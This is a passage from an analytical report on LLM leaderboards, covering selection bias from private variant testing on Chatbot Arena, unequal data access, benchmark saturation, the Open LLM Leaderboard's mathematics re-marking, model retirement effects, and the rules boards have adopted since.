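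The board's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, makes this objection and adds that the simulation mixes up two reasons why one variant might score higher than another: lucky votes and a real preference among voters. Only luck makes the published score wrong. The note describes a different simulation, based on real Arena data and the Bradley–Terry model, in which all the variants are identical. With 50 variants and 3,000 votes each, the best score was about 11 points too high.

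The paper's own formula for identical variants gives a similar answer. A score based on n votes has a standard error of roughly

347 / √n

points, if the contests are evenly matched and there are no ties. With 3,000 votes that is 6.3 points. The paper estimates the bias from 50 variants at 17.7 points, but uses an approximation that is too high for so few draws, and the exact figure is about 14. (The same formula suggests that Cohere's two copies had only about 600 and 1,200 votes, which is why their scores were so uncertain.)

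A later estimate is close to both. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) resampled 4,676 Arena contests to estimate the expected gain from choosing the best of 27 variants. The gain was 45 points with a median of 163 votes per model, and a projected 10 points at 3,464 votes, the median when a model joined the live board. Messing did not co-write the audit but is not disinterested. The paper discloses past work at Meta, shares in several technology companies and an accepted job at Google DeepMind.

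A critic's formula, the board's simulation and an outside estimate all put the effect of luck at 10 to 15 points after about 3,000 votes, so the claimed 100 points is not a sound estimate of misleading inflation.

Real differences between variants can still add far more than luck does. The table shows gains over the average variant under three assumptions about how much the variants truly differ, using the paper's formula with exact values for the best of 27 draws.

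| True spread between variants (standard deviation) | Gain in published score | Part due to real differences | Part due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points (identical copies) | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| 10 points | 24 | 17 | 7 |
| 20 points | 42 | 38 | 4 |

The more the variants differ, the more a developer gains by testing them, and the smaller the share of that gain due to luck. Arena's operators count this in the board's favour, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That's reasonable if the variant that wins votes is also better for other purposes and the developer releases it. The Maverick variant that won votes was not the one released, and its long answers and emoticons cast doubt on whether it was better for other purposes. A developer who tests 27 variants on Arena will tend to choose the one that suits Arena's voters, and a rival who tests only one has no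 such opportunity.

### Small gains and crowded ranks

Arena calls the boost from private testing "minimal", and a model with an 11-point lead over an otherwise equal opponent would win only 51.6 per cent of their contests. But the leading models are so close together that 11 points can still affect the ranking. Hays and colleagues report that in early 2026 the model in first place had a 58 per cent win rate against the one in 20th. That corresponds to a gap of about 56 points, or 3 points per place, so 11 points would move a model up nearly four places on average.

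The board also argues that the bias "quickly goes to zero", because a listed model keeps collecting new votes that had no part in its selection. This is true in the long run. If the votes from before release stay in the calculation, though, the remaining bias is

initial bias × old votes / (old votes + new votes)

An 11-point bias based on 3,000 votes would still be 5.5 points after 3,000 new votes, and would fall to 1 point only after 30,000. The bias is also largest on the day a model joins the board, when its developer is most likely to advertise the score. The board's operators seem to have recognised this, since their reply includes a plan to mark some heavily tested models' scores as provisional. Models they have stopped testing receive no new votes, so their bias remains.

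Willison complained that the board's first statements, on the social network X, didn't address selective publication. The later reply addresses it with the 11-point estimate, but doesn't offer the footnote Willison wanted on each leading model, with the number of variants the developer tested and the scores of the others.

### Copies and hidden attempts

Developers can also gain from repeated entries without testing privately. Hays and colleagues at MIT studied developers who submit several copies of the same model and publish every entry. They assumed that votes follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, which favours the board. Even so, they proved that an extra copy helps a developer whose model has a real but uncertain chance of coming first, because each copy gets its own votes and so another chance at a lucky score. In simulations based on Arena data, some models rose substantially with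 one or a few copies.

The team proposes requiring each developer to rank its own models in advance. If the votes contradict that order, all the models involved get the lowest of their scores. Under this rule, Cohere would have had to rank its two identical copies, and the one that scored 1069 would have kept that score only if Cohere had ranked it first. Otherwise, both would have received 1052. Cohere couldn't have known which copy would be lucky, so on average the second copy would have brought no benefit. The proposal assumes that all entries are public, so to deal with private testing the board would also have to apply it to variants that the developer never releases.

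Outsiders can't subtract the bias from a published score because they don't know how many variants a developer tried or how similar they were. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) instead calculates the largest number of hidden attempts for which a published lead would still be statistically significant. In its examples for benchmark leaderboards, where chance tends to raise or lower related models' scores together, 27 variants increase the lead needed for significance only as much as 5 to 19 independent variants would. Each variant on Arena gets its own votes, so the chance errors should be closer to independent and the correction closer to that for 27 independent variants.

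Yang and Chen also checked 394 leads of one model over the next on the first Open LLM Leaderboard. Of these, 391 were too small to be statistically convincing even if the developer had tested only one model. Hidden selection makes little difference to most neighbouring places on that board because their order was already uncertain.

### Shares of the data

Developers also collect data through private variants. A developer that runs a model on its own servers receives every request the board sends to that model. A developer whose model runs elsewhere may have to ask the board for the data, and can get only 20 per cent of it. Cohere found that raising the number of its variants from one to three increased its share of the requests from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent.

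Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of all the data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared 29.7 per cent. Closed models together received 61.4 per cent. (The Decoder attributes this last figure to OpenAI and Google alone, whose shares add up to only 39.6 per cent.)

Arena rejected the paper's figure of 8.8 per cent for the share of open-source models, and said that open models made up 40.9 per cent in its official statistics. The dispute is mostly about definitions. The paper counts a model as open-source only if its licence is fully permissive, and classes models such as Llama and Gemma as open-weight. It gives closed models a share of 61.4 per cent, open-weight models 29.7 per cent and open-source models 8.8 per cent. The two open groups together come to 38.5 per cent, close to Arena's number. The figures for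 closed companies therefore stand, but quoting the 8.8 per cent without the definition will mislead readers.

The audit also found that the board showed some developers' models much more often than others'. The highest daily rate was about 34 per cent of contests for both Google and OpenAI, and 3.3 per cent for Reka. These rates come from small samples. OpenAI's is 34 contests out of 100 on one day, with a margin of error of about 9 points. Taking each developer's highest rate also tends to raise the figures for developers with many models, because they have more chances of an unusually high day. The paper criticises the same selection effect in scores. Still, neither problem could account for a tenfold difference.

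Chatbot Arena's operators don't deny that they show some developers' models more often than others. They show the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and according to the audit they also favour new models, which include private variants. Large developers have more of both, so these policies give them more data even if the operators don't favour particular companies.

### Training on Arena data

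More data is an advantage only if it helps a developer win votes. Last month's requests can help a developer predict next month's, because some recur. Of the requests sent to Cohere's models in December 2024, 7.3 per cent appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9 per cent counting close matches, though the repeats presumably include many simple greetings.

Singh and colleagues tested the effect of training on Arena data by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model three times, with the same amount of training but a different share of Arena data each time. They used GPT-4o to judge each version against Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena's visitors.

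| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112 per cent in relative terms. With 500 requests, the margin of error is about 4 points, so the improvement is far too large to be chance. The team trained once on each mixture and did not tune the mixtures. It thinks developers with more data could gain more.

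Arena correctly objected that ArenaHard, a fixed test scored by an automatic judge instead of human voters, can't show a gain of 112 per cent on the Arena itself. The paper relies on a 98.6 per cent correlation between ArenaHard and the board's ranking. That correlation shows that the two put existing models in a similar order, but a model trained on Arena data might still gain less with human voters than with GPT-4o. Automatic judges also have their own weaknesses, as the null model's high scores showed.

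The comparison with MMLU is weaker than the paper suggests, because a multiple-choice exam doesn't test the same ability as open conversation. A model that had improved at answering all kinds of requests could produce the same table. To show overfitting, the team would have needed another test of written answers, with requests from people who don't use Arena.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" now makes a narrower claim. The abstract of the earlier version reports gains of up to 112 per cent "on the arena distribution", while the NeurIPS 2025 abstract names ArenaHard as the test. The experiment still makes it likely that Arena data helps a developer on Arena, because the requests in ArenaHard come from Arena's visitors. The three versions of the model were not entered on the live board, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain survives with human voters.

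## Records of ageing: saturated tests, uncorrected scores and closed boards

A score can mislead readers even when no developer has tried to raise it. The test may become too easy to distinguish between good models, or its marking may turn out to be faulty. The board may stop testing the model, or close, while the old scores stay in circulation.

### A suite that became too easy

Hugging Face replaced the Open LLM Leaderboard's benchmarks in June 2024 because of saturation, contamination and errors. Saturation makes an old score less useful for comparing models, even though it doesn't make the score false. A model that makes half as many mistakes as its rival leads by 20 points if the rival scores 60%, but by only 2 points if the rival scores 96%. A few errors in the answer key or a different prompt can then matter more than the difference between the models.

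According to Hugging Face, five of the old leaders kept fairly stable rankings under the new suite: Qwen2-72B-Instruct, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Yi-1.5-34B-Chat, Command R+ and Smaug-72B. The rest of the top ten changed. This doesn't show that the other old leaders had overfitted, because the team began with a hand-picked list of popular models and had not yet tested every model from the old board.

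Some of the new tests were too hard. Few models did better than chance on MuSR, and most were close to chance on GPQA, so these tests separated most models no better than saturated ones would.

*Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) proposes retiring benchmarks for reasons that include saturation, contamination and a high rate of labelling errors, all of which affected the first suite. Its other grounds include tasks that no longer matter and assumptions that no longer hold. Developers have had little reason to follow such advice. According to Latent Space's *Benchmarks 201*, the leading laboratories were still advertising their MMLU and HumanEval scores in 2024, although most models had levelled off at about 90 per cent.

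*Benchmark Health Index* (2026) tries to measure ageing with a single number for each benchmark. Benchmarks widely regarded as saturated averaged 0.225, and those still in use for leading models averaged 0.605. The comparison seems partly circular, since the index is partly based on how widely developers use a benchmark, and the second group consists of benchmarks that developers still include in their reports.

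### Marking 3,751 models again

The second suite's mathematics test had a fault that took about eight months to correct. It used 1,324 problems from the hardest level of MATH, and models had to finish with a set sentence: "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) explains how the marking program could reject a correct answer at each of its three steps:

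1. The program looked for the set sentence. If a model wrote "So it's 1/9" or put its answer in a box, the program found no answer at all.
2. It converted the answer into a mathematical expression. It couldn't read "100%", an interval or a matrix, and it reduced the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 to a plain 0.
3. It compared the result with the reference answer. It treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different, and likewise "k = 1" and "1".

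In February 2025 Hugging Face switched to a more flexible program, Math-Verify, and rescored all 3,751 models submitted since June. The average model gained 4.66 points, or about 61 problems. Algebra scores rose most, by 8.27 points, probably because algebra answers are often sets of several solutions. A few models gained nearly 90 points on the algebra or prealgebra problems.

The gains depended on how each model presented its answers, so the ranking changed. The Qwen models' scores more than doubled, and the scores of the DeepSeek models, which usually box their answers, almost tripled. Nvidia's AceMath models moved to the top of the mathematics ranking.

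The top four models in the overall ranking kept their places, but many others rose by 200 places or more. Mathematics counted for one sixth of the average, so the typical gain in mathematics raised the average by only about 0.8 points. A 30-point gain would have raised it by 5, which is a lot on such a crowded board.

The solved examples in the prompt showed the required sentence, so the old marking arguably tested both mathematics and instruction-following. But the suite already tested instruction-following separately, with IFEval, so a model that ignored the format could lose points twice.

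The correction also casts doubt on the maintainers' suggestion, made in June 2024, that chat training had impaired models' mathematics by making them wordy. In the original scores, chat models sometimes did much worse on MATH than the base models they came from, but some of the chat models may have solved the problems and then phrased the answers in their own way.

A user had reported the problem with the Qwen models well before the correction. Hugging Face corrected every model on the list, whereas the new version of the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard that fixed its AlGhafa bug left out most of the old models. But the corrected scores appeared only four weeks before the English board closed. Anyone who had copied a mathematics score or an average into a paper before the correction had a stale result.

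### Retired models on Chatbot Arena

On a voting leaderboard, a score stays current only if the model keeps receiving votes. Singh and colleagues examined Chatbot Arena's activity from 3 March to 23 April 2025 and found that 205 of its 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in contests. The board's code listed only 47 models as retired. The paper describes the 205 as additional to those 47, but the two groups must overlap because they add up to 252, more than the total. The board had therefore almost stopped testing at least 158 models without listing them as retired.

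The published rule allowed the board to retire a model after 3,000 votes if its series had two newer models "and/or" more than three providers offered a better model at the same or a lower price. Singh and colleagues object that outsiders can't check these decisions, because the rule doesn't define a series and prices vary between hosts.

They also describe open models as far more likely to be retired. Most models of both kinds had been retired, 80 per cent of closed ones and 88 to 89 per cent of open ones, but a closed model was nearly twice as likely to remain in the contests.

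### How one retirement can reorder the rest

Votes on a retired model stay in the Bradley–Terry calculation, which assumes that the kinds of request don't change. Singh and colleagues simulated such a change with four models, A to D, and 2,000 contests. One type of request dominates the first 1,000 contests, and a second type gradually takes over in the rest. Model B beats D 90 per cent of the time on the first type but only 20 per cent on the second.

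The team ranked models A, B, C and D once with all four competing throughout and once with D retired halfway. Retiring D moved A and D down and B and C up, although the models themselves had not changed.

D falls because it leaves before the requests that suit it arrive. A smaller example shows how A can fall too. Suppose there are three models, and each pair meets 100 times in each phase. B's results against D match the paper's percentages, and the other results are invented.

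| Contest | Wins in the first phase | Wins in the second phase |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 30–70 | 60–40 |
| A against D | 60–40 | 80–20 |
| B against D | 90–10 | 20–80 |

If D stays, A leads with 230 wins from its 400 contests, against 220 for B and 150 for D. If D retires after the first phase, B leads with 200 wins from 300 contests, against 150 for A. The order changes because A misses 80 wins over D and B avoids 80 losses to D. The Bradley–Terry model ranks A and B in the same order as these totals in both cases.

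Singh and colleagues treat the ranking with every model present as the true one, which is debatable. In the second phase of the example, A wins 140 contests, D wins 100 and B wins 60, so someone choosing a model for the current kind of request should prefer D to B. But B ranks above D over the full history, even if D never retires. Keeping old models in the contests solves only part of the problem if the board also counts old votes in full.

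The simulation shows that retiring models can distort a ranking, but the swing from 90 to 20 per cent is extreme. The paper doesn't estimate how many places real models gained or lost. In a second simulation, with seven models, the four weakest were ranked in the wrong order when too few contests linked the models. On the live board, old votes still connect many retired models to active ones. The paper warns that these links could break, but doesn't show that they had.

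Arena disputed several of the paper's conclusions but accepted a recommendation for clearer retirement indicators, according to *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*. Readers who see such an indicator know to treat the retired model's score with caution, but it can't correct the scores of the models that remain.

### Models that disappear or change behind the same name

Once a company retires a closed model, nobody outside the company can check its old scores or run it on a new test, so leaderboards have to stop testing it. *When the Model Retires* (2026) cites trackers' estimates that a commercially hosted model usually lasts 6 to 12 months, down from 18 to 24. Anthropic retired every Claude 3 model between October 2025 and April 2026, with 60 to 114 days' notice. OpenAI scheduled GPT-4, o1 and several other models for shutdown on 23 October 2026.

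A hosted model can also change while its name stays the same. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes at 189 endpoints, the addresses where companies serve particular models. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and asked for one token in reply and the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so they compared averages over neighbouring sets of 24 requests and flagged only large, sudden shifts.

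They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. The rate was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, so if changes occur at random, more than half of endpoints would change at least once in a year. The rate varied widely between companies. Fireworks had nine suspected changes at 14 endpoints, while OpenAI had none at 19.

Thirty-four of the 37 changes involved open-weight models. A company that serves such a model can compress it, replace the software or alter the instructions the model receives, even though a downloaded copy doesn't change.

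The study can't show how much any of these changes would affect a leaderboard score. The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning, and it can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. One of the changes was probably a superficial adjustment to how the system splits text into tokens. The companies Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly.

Still, the check is cheap enough for any board to use. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that hourly monitoring costs $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for repeatedly asking 100 MMLU questions. A board could run the check continuously and repeat the full test only after an alert.

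### Boards that stop

The Open LLM Leaderboard stopped accepting models on 13 March 2025, after testing more than 11,000 since 2023. Kearns reports that its maintainers thought the tests no longer suited a field moving towards reasoning models. Its second suite of tests had lasted less than nine months. Nolan (2025) reports in *Fortune* that Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf said in May that saturation was making it harder to tell which model was best. Wolf suggested testing agents and specific uses instead.

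The day after the closure, burtenshaw posted a list of other boards on Hugging Face and argued that sharing the work among many groups was more sustainable than "leaning on a single company to evaluate all LLMs". One user replied that the closed board had been the place where independent developers could compare their models with everyone else's, and that it had only needed new test data every few months. The complaint has some merit. The suggested boards included ones for image-and-text models, agents and reward models (which score other models' answers during training), but none of these replaces a general test that anyone with a small fine-tuned language model can enter.

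The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) closed its own leaderboard site in spring 2025. According to Ai2's *Leaderboards* page, the site would be archived in mid-May, with past results still on display but no new submissions. An earlier version of the page gave the date as the end of April. Neither version includes a reason.

Most boards that fail do so with less public notice. In *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)*, Zhao, Bangash and colleagues (2024) found 379 leaderboards on Hugging Face and excluded 101 of them, or 27 per cent, because they kept crashing when rechecked every two weeks. Elsewhere in the paper they report 135 with such errors, which would be 36 per cent. Neither figure measures how many boards were abandoned, because an operator may eventually repair a crash, and an abandoned board may keep loading for years without updates.

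Zhao and colleagues reported the faults they found to the boards' operators, who had resolved 35 per cent of them at first and 44 per cent four months later. Some of the unresolved reports may have been mistaken, but operators later accepted others that they had initially dismissed.

The delay between a model's release and its first score on a board is harder to establish. Zhao and colleagues worked mainly from documents and code histories, which they note rarely reveal delays in testing. Measuring the delay would require recording both dates for each model across many boards.

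### What archived results are still good for

A closed board can still be a good record of the models it tested. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* contains the first version's results, with about 7,000 models in its main table. The second version's data are also public, and Kearns's analysis of general ability relied on them, as did much of the evidence on how averages hide differences between tests. Kalai and colleagues included the board in their review of scoring rules because so many people had cited it, although its updates had stopped.

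Archives also show how the field developed. Hugging Face reviewed more than 7,400 models from the first version and saw a strong trend towards smaller yet better-performing models. A ranking from a single day couldn't have shown this trend, and deleting old models from the board would have removed the evidence for it.

The scores also remain useful as a baseline. A developer who runs a new model with the same questions, prompts and marking program can compare it with thousands of older ones. Scores from different versions can't be compared, because the second suite was much harder and used normalised scores.

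*M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation in many languages, keeps its archive on the live board. It never removes a model, and it keeps each score under the test version that produced it. The board shows only models from the past 12 months unless readers ask for older ones, and it labels models whose hosted service has closed.

A closed leaderboard is least useful for choosing a current model, because the best candidates may have been released after its last test. Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation* still recommends the closed Open LLM Leaderboard for finding the best base models in English.

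## Rules that boards have adopted, and how well they work

Leaderboard operators have responded to contamination, selective publication and stale results with new rules. Some hide their questions or replace them regularly. Others number each version of a test suite, limit how many models a developer may enter, or keep every result on display. There are good experimental and statistical reasons to expect several of these rules to work, but operators rarely compare rankings before and after introducing a rule.

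### How common the rules are

The nearest thing to a count is the 2025 survey of 24 leaderboards by Suri and colleagues. It records how each board ranks models, whether outsiders can see the test data and whether the board accepts outside models. The last two are closely related:

| | Accepts outside models | Doesn't accept them |
|---|---|---|
| Public test data | 12 | 5 |
| Hidden test data | 1 | 6 |

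Boards that hide their test data nearly always choose which models to test, too. The only exception in the survey is the UGI Leaderboard. Choosing the models makes some sense, since every outside entry gives a developer another look at the scores, but it leaves makers of small fine-tuned models with hardly any hidden tests to enter.

Ten of the 15 benchmark leaderboards publish their questions. "Public" means something different on the nine voting leaderboards, because visitors write their own requests or choose from a fixed set.

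Suri and colleagues were studying how attackers could use leaderboards to spread malicious models, and they didn't choose their 24 entries at random. Five belong to one company, Artificial Analysis, which gives no clear guidance on how it selects models. The pattern holds without those five, since 12 of the remaining 15 public boards accept outside models and only one of the four hidden ones does. One board, MTEB, even lets developers submit scores they computed themselves. The founders of the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard had considered such scores too hard to verify.

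The survey doesn't cover renewed tests, version numbers, submission limits or permanent results, so it can't show how common those are.

### Hidden tests

Some boards keep their test questions private, which prevents developers from training models on them. According to Hugging Face, Scale's SEAL laboratory keeps the 1,000 prompts of its Arabic board permanently private, as it does with its boards for other languages. Suri and colleagues mark SEAL's data as hidden in their table, but cite SEAL in the text as a board that releases its data. BALSAM, the Saudi-run Arabic benchmark, also keeps its test sets private.

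The best evidence for hiding tests comes from outside SEAL and BALSAM. Roelofs and colleagues found little overfitting in Kaggle contests, which hide the answers, and results on the privately written GSM1k problems showed that the public GSM8K test had overstated the ability of a few models. Nobody appears to have made a similar comparison for SEAL or BALSAM. That would require giving the same models a public and a hidden test of equal difficulty, then checking which models did worse on the hidden one.

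To test a closed model, a board has to send its hidden questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could record them. The answer key remains secret, but the developer can write its own answers. If the board uses an ordinary customer account, its questions arrive among millions of other requests, which makes them harder to spot but doesn't stop the developer from recording them.

Hiding the test answers doesn't prevent lucky scores, and it doesn't stop Blum and Hardt's random-guessing attack if a board reports exact scores for an unlimited number of entries.

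The main drawback of keeping questions private is that outsiders can't find the board's mistakes. On the Arabic boards, people found wrong answer keys, missing passages and a faulty marking program because the questions or the code were public. A check of the questions for the QIMMA leaderboard removed 1.1 per cent of them. At that rate, BALSAM's 50,000 questions would include about 550 bad ones, and only its organisers could find them.

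### Renewed tests

Other boards replace their questions before developers have much time to train on them. AraGen keeps each Arabic test private for one cycle and then replaces it with a new one. LiveBench adds new questions regularly, and MathArena tests models on recent mathematics contests and papers.

A question written after a model finished training can't have been in its training data, which is better protection than any filter. But a developer can still train a model on questions of the same kind, and the MuSR experiment showed that testing it on a new batch of such questions won't reveal this.

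Renewal also makes scores from different dates hard to compare. A newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko lists three MathArena results for one Chinese model, Kimi K2.6:

| Test | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from research papers, January 2026 | 71.74 | 3rd of 26 |
| USAMO 2026, the United States olympiad | 51.19 | 3rd of 7 |
| A test called ARXIV_FALSE, March | 15.62 | 2nd of 8 |

The model has its best rank on the test where it has its lowest score. The scores depend heavily on how hard each test was, and the ranks depend on which models took that test. Neither column can be used to tell whether the model is better or worse than one that only took last year's tests.

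A board can link two editions of its test by running some of the same models on both. If ten reference models average 60 on the old questions and 50 on the new ones, the new set is about 10 points harder for them, and adding 10 to a new model's score gives a rough equivalent on the old scale. This adjustment is too large if the reference models had trained on the old questions, because part of their drop then comes from losing that advantage rather than from harder questions.

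New questions take a lot of work to write, so renewed tests tend to be short. The USAMO has six problems, and solving one more raises a score by up to 17 percentage points. LiveBench's instruction-following category, with only 50 tasks, needed the largest correction for luck of the benchmarks Xu and colleagues studied. A board that renews its tests to avoid contamination may therefore get noisier scores.

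Voting leaderboards have a steady supply of new questions because visitors write them. In July 2026, however, Arena added AutoEvals, a ranking based on reward models, which score answers automatically. Arena's *Product Changelog* says these reward models draw on millions of past user preferences. The ranking doesn't have to wait for voters, but developers can tune their models to score well with the automatic judge. The null model, which returned the same text to every request, showed how badly some earlier automatic judges could fail.

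### Version numbers and logged changes

When a board changes its questions or marking, readers can use version numbers to tell which scores are comparable. Artificial Analysis numbers the editions of its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, and reached version 5 in October 2026. Version numbers help only if people quote them with the scores. Doroshenko's newsletter, from spring 2026, reports an index score of 57.28 for Claude Opus 4.7, third of 461 models, but doesn't state the version. A reader who found that figure in November could easily compare it with scores from a different edition.

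Rescoring old models helps readers more than a version number does, because it lets them compare old and new models directly. Hugging Face rescored old models when it fixed the marking of mathematics answers on its English board. The second version of the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard kept a few of the old tests but opened with scores for only about 80 models, so most of the 700 on the first version had no new score.

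Arena has logged changes to its methods in its *Leaderboard Changelog* since July 2025, and in some entries it admits that an earlier measure rewarded the wrong thing. Until September 2026, its "steerability" score for agents measured whether a model fixed a mistake right after the user corrected it. An agent that made 2 mistakes in 100 turns and fixed 1 of them would score 50 per cent, while one that made 20 and fixed 15 would score 75 per cent. The new score covers every turn that Arena can judge, so an agent gets credit for being right the first time.

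In October Arena replaced another score that had the same fault. The old score measured how quickly an agent recovered from a failed command, so an agent whose commands never failed got no credit. The simple rules for detecting failures had also flagged correct tests and empty searches, and a language model now detects failures instead. Arena reported that many models' scores shifted and promised to publish recalculated scores for both measures.

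A model's score can also change when the other models on the board change. If a board reports results relative to the average, a model that succeeds on 60 per cent of tasks gets +10 when the average is 50, but only +5 once stronger new models have raised the average to 55. On 18 November 2026 Arena began anchoring its agent scores to a set of established models to prevent this. Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces the company's announcements, adds that readers can also view the raw scores. Arena will probably have to replace the anchors, since companies often retire closed models within a year, and each replacement could shift the scale slightly.

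Some logged changes affect the statistics behind the ranking. In March 2026 Arena began turning 10 per cent of its ordinary one-model chats into contests between two models, and in May it started to count these votes. It found that voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the same developer as the one they had been chatting with. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry model. For the first, the probability that model i, on the left, beats model j becomes

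P(i beats j) = cπ_i / (cπ_i + π_j)

where π is a model's strength, as before, and c is the size of the bias. If c were 1.2, two equal models would split the votes about 55 to 45, and the calculation would attribute the difference to position instead of strength. Arena's log explains the correction but doesn't give a value for either bias, so readers can't judge how much it matters. The new contests also contain longer and harder requests, and more programming. A model's score could therefore change in May although neither the model nor its rivals had.

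### Submission limits and permanent results

The second version of the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard limits each organisation to five submissions a week. Hugging Face says the limit is meant to share the board's computing resources among more organisations, and it seems sensible for that purpose.

The submission limit is weak protection against gaming. An organisation that uses its full allowance can enter 20 models in four weeks and 260 in a year. On a 500-task test, the best of 20 equally good models would score 2 to 3 points too high by luck. The Arabic suite has many more questions, so luck matters less, but a developer can still look for the variant that best suits those questions. Developers can do most of this work without submitting anything, because the questions are public and can be run on their own machines.

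A board can counter selective publication by keeping every result public. The Open LLM Leaderboard wrote the scores from each finished run to a public dataset, so if a developer entered ten variants, all ten scores were public. On Chatbot Arena, by contrast, researchers needed a script that queried the models to find Meta's private variants.

A public record leaves the best score unchanged, but it lets readers count a developer's entries and check, with a method like Yang and Chen's, whether a lead is still convincing after that many attempts. However, the record covers only entries to the board, so a developer can test 50 variants privately on public questions, submit one and appear to have tried only once. Permanent results therefore work best on boards whose tests developers can't reproduce, such as Arena, where the votes have to come from visitors.

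Hugging Face's English board and HELM also publish the models' answers, which lets readers discover that a marking program rejects "1/9" or that a high-scoring model gives every user the same reply. Publishing answers is hard to combine with a hidden test, because an answer often reveals the question. An operator has to choose between letting outsiders check the marking and keeping the questions from developers, at least until the board has replaced those questions.

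### Ranges and separate scores

Arena's founders originally let models with overlapping margins of error share a rank. Arena now gives each model a unique "raw rank" and shows a "rank spread" next to it, from the best to the worst position that the margins allow. A model might be listed as fourth, with a spread of 2 to 9. Xu and colleagues build their tiers from similar rank intervals.

Readers now get more information than under the shared ranks, but the most prominent number, the rank, has become more precise than the data justify. A developer can advertise fourth place and leave out the spread, which was harder when several models shared the place. It is unclear whether people who choose models pay attention to the spread. Researchers could easily test this by showing one group the raw ranks and another the ranks with spreads, then comparing their choices.

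Separate scores by task help readers whose needs differ from the average. In November 2026 Arena added six narrower indexes to its agent leaderboard, including ones for coding, chat and tool use. It also dropped a measure of how often agents call tools that don't exist, because leading models now rarely do so. The measure would soon have done little to distinguish them. Splitting a ranking leaves less data for each part. When Jung and colleagues divided Arena's votes into 53 categories, a typical model's win rate in a category had a margin of error of about 12 points.

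Hugging Face has also moved towards separate scores. OpenEvals' *Official Benchmarks Leaderboard 2026* (2026) covers 11 benchmarks that the company treats as official, in mathematics, knowledge, coding, vision, agents and language. Readers can filter by category and sort by any column, so someone who needs a model for programming can start with the coding scores. Like its predecessor, the board leaves out closed models, so it can help readers choose between open models but not decide whether one is good enough to replace a commercial service.

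### What Arena adopted after the audit

Singh and colleagues ended their audit of Chatbot Arena with five recommendations. Arena's current policy adopts one in full and two at most in part:

| Recommendation | Arena's current rule | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant, and let no developer withdraw one | Once tests of a public model begin, Arena will publish the score; scores of unreleased models go only to the developer | In part |
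| Set a public limit on private variants per developer | Developers may test multiple variants, "subject to our system's constraints" | No |
| Retire open and closed models evenly | Arena "reserve[s] the right" to retire models, with no rule about open and closed ones | No |
| Choose contests by how much they would improve the ranking | Public models typically have equal chances, with adjustments | In part |
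| Disclose which models the board has retired | Arena keeps a public list | Yes |

An earlier version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* dates the list of retired models to 15 June 2025, less than two months after the audit. The list addresses the complaint that the board had quietly stopped testing many models.

Arena has not accepted the central recommendation, to limit private variants or publish all their scores. It presents private testing as a benefit to the public, telling visitors that companies would otherwise compare their variants internally and that votes on codenamed models influence which ones companies develop further. Both claims are true, but readers still can't tell how many variants a company tested to get a published score.

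In its reply to the audit, Arena had also promised to mark a model's score as provisional until the model received 2,000 votes after release, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The current rule improves on this by covering any model that a developer first tested anonymously, but it replaces 2,000 with "enough fresh votes".

The label warns readers about the bias but doesn't remove it. If votes from before release stay in the calculation, the bias fades slowly. An 11-point bias from 3,000 early votes would still be 6.6 points after 2,000 new ones. Discarding the early votes removes the bias at once, but raises the standard error from about 5 points to 8. The noisier score seems fairer, because its error doesn't favour the developer who tested most. Arena is able to discard early votes, since in July 2026 it recalculated the scores of Claude Fable 5 on four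 of its boards from votes cast since the start of that month, though it didn't give the reason in the log.

Under Arena's strictest new rule, Meta's experimental Llama 4 Maverick could not have stayed on the board. A developer can get an unreleased model onto the public ranking only by making it available to everyone in Arena's direct chat and publicly committing to release it within two weeks. The developer must also confirm in writing that the ranked and released versions are identical, and keep the model accessible for at least 30 days. If the released model differs, Arena removes it until it has been retested.

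The rule depends on someone noticing a difference between the tested version and the released one. Arena could enter the released version separately, as it did with Maverick, but with 2,000 votes on each version, only a gap of more than about 22 points would be statistically significant. A developer could make a change that affected the score by less than that without much risk of being caught.

Other parts of the policy still allow large differences in access to data. Every contest must include at least one public model, and at least 20 per cent of contests must be between public models only. Unreleased models can therefore appear in up to 80 per cent of contests and write up to 40 per cent of all answers. Under the earlier policy, Arena shared at most 20 per cent of the votes with the developer of an unreleased model. The current policy provides for sharing conversation data with developers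 "to help them improve their models" and sets no limit.

Arena's policy has become less informative about which models might get extra contests. In the 30 April version of *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena disclosed that new and leading public models might get them. The current text mentions only adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience". The April version also let developers choose a system prompt, a standing set of instructions, for a public model. The current text omits that option. If Arena has ended it, the models on the board should behave more like the ones people use.

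The policy sets out what Arena permits, but it would take another audit to find out what developers do. Running the 2025 script again could show whether a few companies still test far more variants than the rest.

### Selling evaluations to the companies on the board

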